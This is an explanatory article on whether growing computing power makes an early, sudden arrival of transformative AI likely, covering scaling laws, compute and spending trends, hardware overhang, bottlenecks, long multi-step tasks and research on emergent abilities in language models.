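# Growth in computing power and the chance that transformative AI arrives suddenly and early

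## What is the argument?

The computing power, or compute, used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Forecasters often extend trends like this one to estimate when very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Some researchers think this method understates the chance that it arrives early and with little warning. One good idea from machine learning or the study of the brain might make far better use of existing hardware, or AI systems might begin to speed up AI research. Other researchers reply that good ideas have been arriving all along and that the trends already include their effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically.

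### Compute, training and scaling laws

The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures how fast a chip does it. The numbers are very large, so people usually compare them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Training compute is the FLOP that a developer spends to produce one finished model. Inference compute goes on running that model afterwards, every time somebody asks it something. Research compute pays for the experiments apart from the final training run, including many models that nobody outside the company ever sees, and it is larger than most people assume. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research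 and development in 2024, and that final training runs took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they get 22.6% and 12.3%. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so research probably has a somewhat smaller share of the actual FLOP.)

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. Data enter as numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives according to the weights and passes on the result. In a network for images, the early layers may pick out edges and the later ones may combine edges into faces or objects, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and nobody writes these features in by hand.

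Training sets a language model's weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, and then refine the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and running the finished model takes about 2. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same compute would run the finished model over roughly 4 trillion tokens, so anyone with enough compute to train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

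A scaling law is a formula that links a model's error to the resources that went into it. The usual error measure for language models, the loss, is lower when the model predicts text better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor and found α to be about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million, or between eight and nine years of growth at fivefold a year. The curves held over many orders of magnitude, which is why the field relies on them, but they are fits to a particular range and a particular setup.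 They also describe loss, and a loss figure does not tell anyone which skills a model has.

Better training methods can get more performance from the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should instead grow equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as the earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

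That gain required no extra chips. It is an example of software progress, which means better algorithms and data that reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces that compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the accumulated gains. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods a hundred times as efficient as an older baseline counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software progress, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, so the uncertainty is much larger than for the hardware.

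### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary enough to affect predictions of when it will arrive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a 2023 Google DeepMind scale, which placed the chatbots of the time at its lowest level, "emerging" AGI.

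Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not its abilities, so several narrower systems could in principle bring about such a transition without any of them being AGI.

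AGI could also exist for some time without transforming much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that AGI would not shock the economy, because technologies take decades to spread through firms and institutions. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. This is some evidence against such a slow spread, though opening a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital around one. The argument from computing power is mainly about when the ability arrives. Concluding that the world would change just as fast requires a further premise about adoption, or about AI that carries out much of the adoption itself.

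### The argument, step by step

Its parts are old. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine more probable than not within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the 1970s the AI pioneer John McCarthy held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was short of theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy's student Hans Moravec thought it was short of raw power, as Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) Moravec compared the retina with vision programs that do a similar job,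 scaled up to the whole brain, and arrived at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which cheap machines were to reach in the 2020s. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computation around 2023, but called hardware necessary and not sufficient, and looked to reverse engineering of the brain for the software. The modern argument takes the missing ideas from McCarthy and the growing hardware from Moravec:

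1. The compute available to AI developers grows exponentially.
2. More compute makes more approaches workable and more experiments affordable.
3. Nobody knows which missing idea, if any, separates present systems from AGI.
4. Researchers who find such an idea late can run it on far more hardware than researchers who find it early.
5. So the time remaining until AGI could shrink abruptly.

The second step has some historical support. By Moravec's account, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS because funding was thin and more groups shared it. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs using approaches that people had written off began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Moravec was an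 advocate and algorithms also improved in those years. Epoch AI's essay gives two more recent examples, training on human feedback and training models to reason. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, from 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The third step is that we don't know which ideas, if any, are still missing for AGI, and the strength of the argument depends on how many there are. If none are missing, developers can reach AGI by scaling up what they have, and a trend line may predict the date well enough. If a dozen separate ideas are missing, finding one of them changes little. The argument is strongest if only one or two are missing, because one or two discoveries would then be enough.

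An example with invented numbers shows how much the fourth step establishes. Suppose AGI would take 10³² FLOP with present methods, a new idea cuts this to 10²⁸, and training compute grows fivefold a year. If researchers find the idea when the largest training runs use 10²² FLOP, the wait falls from about 14 years to between eight and nine. If they find it when the largest runs already use 10²⁸, the wait falls from almost six years to nothing. The idea saves the same number of years in both cases, but the late discovery gives no warning, while the early one leaves more than eight years to watch training compute approach the required level. If the idea comes later still, there is hardware left over for running copies. This is known as hardware overhang, and an entry on the forum LessWrong describes it in terms of AGIs that need only a small fraction of the available machines.

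The argument is a reason to assign early arrival a higher probability than a single trend line implies, though it doesn't predict a date. How much higher depends on the forecasting method.

### Three routes to a sudden arrival

Writers on the subject often slide between three quite different events.

A new algorithm reduces the compute that AGI requires, so hardware that keeps growing as before reaches that amount sooner. The invented numbers above illustrate this route. A discovery in neuroscience would have the same effect if engineers could turn it into a better learning method.

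A new ability can appear once a model is large enough, without any new idea. Developers train a larger model with the same method, the loss falls about as far as the scaling law predicted, and the model has a skill that smaller ones lacked. Moravec described something like this for robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches as a smart bomb does, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Robots gained these abilities in steps as computing power grew smoothly. People have mostly learned where such thresholds lie by crossing them, so it is hard to predict from the trend in computing power when a new ability will appear.

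AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop. The research produces better systems, or more copies running on the same chips, and these do more of the research. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simple models that Epoch AI's essay reviews, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

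One of these events could cause another. A threshold in programming skill might start the research loop, and the loop might lead to the new algorithm. But evidence for one event is not necessarily evidence for another. A skill that appears suddenly in a larger model doesn't suggest that there is an algorithm that needs much less computing power, and a laboratory whose AI writes most of its code may still have an r well below 1.

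### The case that breakthroughs are already in the trend

People who expect steady progress argue that the trend is made up of breakthroughs. In an early version of this argument, Kurzweil said that each computing technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all, and that a new one takes over as the old one slows down. Across 49 machines and five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, the S-curves added up to one smooth curve of rising speed per dollar. By the same reasoning, the growth rates of the past decade already include Chinchilla's recipe and the first models trained to reason, so a forecaster who adds a breakthrough on top of the trend counts it twice.

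Even very large gains from algorithms can look gradual from year to year. The LessWrong entry cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Spread evenly over the fifteen years, the gain from algorithms is about a doubling each year.

A stronger form of the view holds that progress depends on its inputs, above all compute. In experiments discussed in Epoch AI's essay, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text.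 So progress that looked like a stream of inventions may have come mostly from two inventions and a great deal of scaling. An idea of this sort would start with a modest advantage that grew as developers built larger models, so it would not cause a sudden jump.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Also, the finding supports steady progress only for ideas that people discover while compute is still scarce. If an idea helps more at larger scale, researchers who discover it once compute is abundant can get most of the benefit in their first big training run, as the fourth step of the argument requires.

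The disagreement is largely about the size of discoveries. Many small discoveries average out, which makes the trend a good guide. But if most progress comes from a few large ones, a curve fitted to ten or fifteen years reflects only the sizes that happened to turn up in that period, and it gives no information about a larger one. Trends can also change. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. A forecast based only on the earlier models would have predicted less than half the rate that followed.

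## How fast is computing power growing, and can it last?

Plenty of hardware will be available for a late discovery only if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives three growth rates to compare with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The cost of training has multiplied by 3.5 each year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing by a factor of roughly 6 in 2023.

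The cost and price figures together account for the growth in training compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. About three quarters of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from higher spending, and a quarter from cheaper computation. Training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of chips, and they cannot do so indefinitely.

These rates are approximate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4 to 6 times a year and that performance per dollar improves 36% to 66% a year. It notes that performance per dollar improved very little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant, and Nvidia was between chip generations at the time.

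### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into its parts. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69 times a year, the length of the run 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. So more chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third and faster chips the rest. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that the same analysis finds for training compute directly, because some details are missing for some models.)

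The performance of AI supercomputers has grown more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. The systems used for the largest runs grew faster. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates their growth at a factor of 3.55 a year by comparing the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for the rest of the fivefold annual growth in training compute (3.55 × 1.4 ≈ 5).

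### Are the largest runs still on trend?

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, sixteen months later. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by Vladimir Nesov, uses public clues about chips and data centres to put the largest pretraining run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of that. This is one analyst's estimate, and it covers only pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Including the later training that refines the model would close some of the gap.

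OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, but it trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* acknowledges that the scaling of training compute had slowed and expects a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore mainly describes 2020 to early 2025. Meanwhile, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster, post-2024 rate.

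According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, people who expect larger runs to resume attribute the pause to two temporary causes. Data centres take time to build, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Construction continued in the meantime. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month, and expected another to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A developer with a good reason to train a far larger model could therefore do so without waiting for new buildings, and training compute could jump several-fold in a single generation of models.

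### When would one run need every chip?

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year and the supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share started at 3% of the world's AI compute, it would reach 96% five years later, because five doublings multiply it by 32.

Training Grok 4 used about half a percent of the computation that all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 could do in a year. Epoch AI measures the world's AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip (*AI Chip Sales*). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025, and the total tripled during that year, so there were perhaps 11 million in mid-2025. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a training run typically gets around 30% of that, so all the chips together could do about 10²⁹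 FLOP in a year. If the share used by a single training run doubled every year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 100% in early 2033.

No developer has all the chips, though. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for research and training. If the largest run can use at most 6% of the world's compute, it reaches that limit in early 2029. These inputs are rough, but a twofold error in any of them moves the date by only one year. Developers will probably reach other limits sooner.

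### Run length

A developer largely commits to its methods and chips when a run begins. Better ones keep appearing, so past a certain length it would do better to start later. Suppose methods and chips together improve by a factor of g each year. Among runs that all finish on the same date, a run lasting T years achieves effective compute proportional to

T × g^(−T)

which is greatest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months. At their present rate of lengthening, runs reach this limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

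From then on, growth would fall from five times to about 3.6 times a year unless developers used more chips to compensate, either by building faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Faster software progress shortens the limit on run length. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay, the same formula gives a run of less than five months.

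### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because their parent companies use many chips for other things. Together the five developers had about 6 million of the perhaps 16 million in operation. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

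The leading laboratories can therefore outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking over other users' chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. They have kept up the pace so far, with Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

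A laboratory can also move compute from experiments to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so there is room to do this. But the laboratory would then run fewer experiments, and much of its software progress comes from them.

### Money

The computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year because spending and chip performance per dollar are both rising. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which together give 2.5-fold growth (1.7 × 1.49). If spending went flat, the computing power sold would grow by only about 49% a year.

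In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put cloud companies' expected AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, including some for leases, power contracts and upkeep. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of the largest companies was on course to overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing.

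Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at around $2 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $370 million. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run in 2030 would cost about $680 billion, roughly the cloud companies' whole AI budget for 2026.

Recent lending suggests that money will keep pace, at least for the next few years. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the programme. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Broadcom,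 which profits from the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Broadcom and the lenders intend the chip deal to be the first of many, covering more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

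This is good evidence that a laboratory doesn't need the cash in hand before it builds, but weaker evidence about the later 2020s. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost about $690 billion, excluding buildings. Guarantees in the same proportion would come to $600 billion, and the guarantors would have to be able to honour them.

Growth will be harder to sustain once the laboratories have taken over most of the world's AI compute. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, total capital spending would then have to rise about 2.7 times a year, even with chips improving at the present rate. Spending would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of the present output of the United States. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

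### Electricity, chip manufacture and construction

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power tripled each year while computing power quadrupled, so more efficient chips accounted for only a small part of the growth. Five more years of tripling would take OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, enough to supply some 365 million American homes at average household consumption, or more than one per American. OpenAI forecasts slower growth. It expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, now holds the record with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Nine months at that site would be enough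 for a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the computation used to train Grok 4.

In 2025 the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after allowing for competing laboratories and the chips that serve users. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, training runs would reach that size in early 2030. The estimate ranges from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and runs would pass the lower figure in late 2028.

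Training text is also limited. The same study estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words and will grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the usable data. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the new text it would ideally train on. Developers can repeat text or generate more, but extra compute may then improve the model less.

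Construction time could slow growth even if nothing runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once. They will build in stages and look at the returns before paying for the next one, and each stage takes longer than the last:

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
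| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. That pace would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

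One obvious weakness of the forecast, acknowledged in its text, is that builders can hurry. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is normal. The slowdown also hasn't shown up in OpenAI's budget so far. The company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 figure. The long lead times at the bottom of the table are harder to dispute, because building data centres faster doesn't produce a new chip factory.

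### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Nesov expects the largest pretraining run to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. That is growth by a factor of almost 4 a year up to 2028 and about 2.2 a year afterwards.

To turn a slowdown of this kind into years of delay, a forecaster needs a link between compute and ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the evaluator METR's "time horizon": the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled every seven months. Their model has two equations:

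Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the accumulated gain from software progress, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. In the second equation, more experiments speed up software progress, but ideas may become harder to find as they accumulate. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

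Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially at steady rates. In this model, that requires F to be a power law and the time horizon's growth rate to be proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed from 5x to 2.2x a year, which halves the rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation after they allowed for differences between families and tests, and 95% after they also corrected for how well each model's size matched its amount of training text. The trend showed signs of flattening at the top. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right given that they had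 only two families and 30 data points.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require falls after the slowdown. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability slip by seven years instead of two.

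Whitfill and colleagues' main model has a weak point, which they state openly: it treats compute as the only input to software progress, so a surge in research labour makes no difference. If human researchers are added as an input, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model applies only until AI systems do much of the research, which could break the link between compute growth and software progress. The projected slowdown in compute growth starts around 2028, so it mostly delays milestones in the 2030s. If a breakthrough came before then, compute would still be growing at close to its old rate. If it came later, more hardware would be available in total, because even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years. Slower growth would, however, lower the chance of crossing an unknown threshold in any given year.

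## Can steady growth produce a sudden jump?

Computing power can grow at a steady rate while the usefulness of AI changes abruptly. This can happen when a task has many steps and a model has to get all of them right. It can also happen when a technology improves for years before it meets some minimum requirement, because the accumulated improvement then takes effect at once.

### Tasks with many steps

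Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

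Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. Halving its error rate per step from 10% to 5% leaves it almost useless, but halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding. The early progress is also hard to detect. At a 10% error rate, the model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of a thousand such tasks.

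How suddenly this happens depends on how quickly the error rate falls. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance of completing the task, the model has to cut its error rate about 22-fold, which is four to five halvings. The factor is nearly the same for a task of 1,000 steps. Longer tasks become feasible later, but the change from unreliable to reliable takes about as long. Under these simple assumptions, METR's time horizon at 50% success doubles each time the error rate halves. At its past pace of one doubling every seven months, the change from 10% to 90% takes a little over two and a half years. That is quick for an economy, but anyone who tests new models regularly would notice the improvement before the task became reliable.

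Real mistakes are not independent, and a model can sometimes notice and fix them, which could make the change much more sudden. If a model with 90% reliability per step learned to catch nine out of ten of its own errors, its effective reliability would be 99%, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 0.003% to 37%. So one new skill could make a class of long tasks feasible without making the model any better at the individual steps.

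### Minimum requirements

Atlantic crossings illustrate the other mechanism. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes how the fastest passenger liners gained speed gradually over about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, a speed that ocean liners did not average until 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft grew faster every year but did not affect the transatlantic record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

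The size of such a jump depends on how long the requirement keeps the new technology out of use and how much faster that technology improves than the old one in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives self-driving cars as a similar case. A self-driving car has to be safe in every situation before it can replace a driver. By then it may be far better than people at some parts of driving, such as noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when these cars become common.

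A new technology can often help people before it can replace them, so its effects can build gradually. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so there will be no jump in navigation when cars drive themselves. A large jump is more likely where a partly capable system is of little use, or where the law forbids using one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have looked for such jumps in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper plots published test scores for several families of models against training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²²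 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ FLOP. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

Some techniques also helped only larger models. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow instructions made the smaller ones worse.

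In one case, well-informed researchers thought the field needed a new idea when more compute was enough. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault and suggested trying a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design but used about eight times as much compute, and it scored clearly above chance.

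*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The explanation uses the same formula as the chain of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability about p^L. Per-token accuracy can then improve smoothly while the share of perfect answers rises sharply.

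"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The share of perfect answers jumped in the largest model, but when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smaller models gave perfect answers more often than chance. The paper also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

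Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise, which a forecaster needs to know.

Which measure is better depends on its purpose. Someone doing accounts needs every digit to be right, so a jump in perfect answers is a real change in what the model is good for. For early warning, a score that gives partial credit is more useful. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore suggests that people might get more warning, but it does not show that useful abilities arrive gradually.

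Later work made the jumps seem more predictable, but also more real in some respects. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that the early studies tested very few models, sometimes only five across many orders of magnitude of compute. With more models, the apparent jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks became steep but smooth curves. Results from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where a curve would turn upwards.

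*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance rose above chance only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when measured with a continuous score. The paper concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict these abilities. This conflicts with more optimistic results on forecasting, and predictability probably varies by task.

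The most recent evidence comes from individual training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten models of each size that differed in their random starting weights. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability of giving the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. The timing of this rise varied at random between runs, and some of the smallest models never showed it. It came earlier on average in larger models.

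Baherwani and colleagues also found that the jump happened because the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When they copied these attention patterns from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, this closed most of the performance gap between the two.

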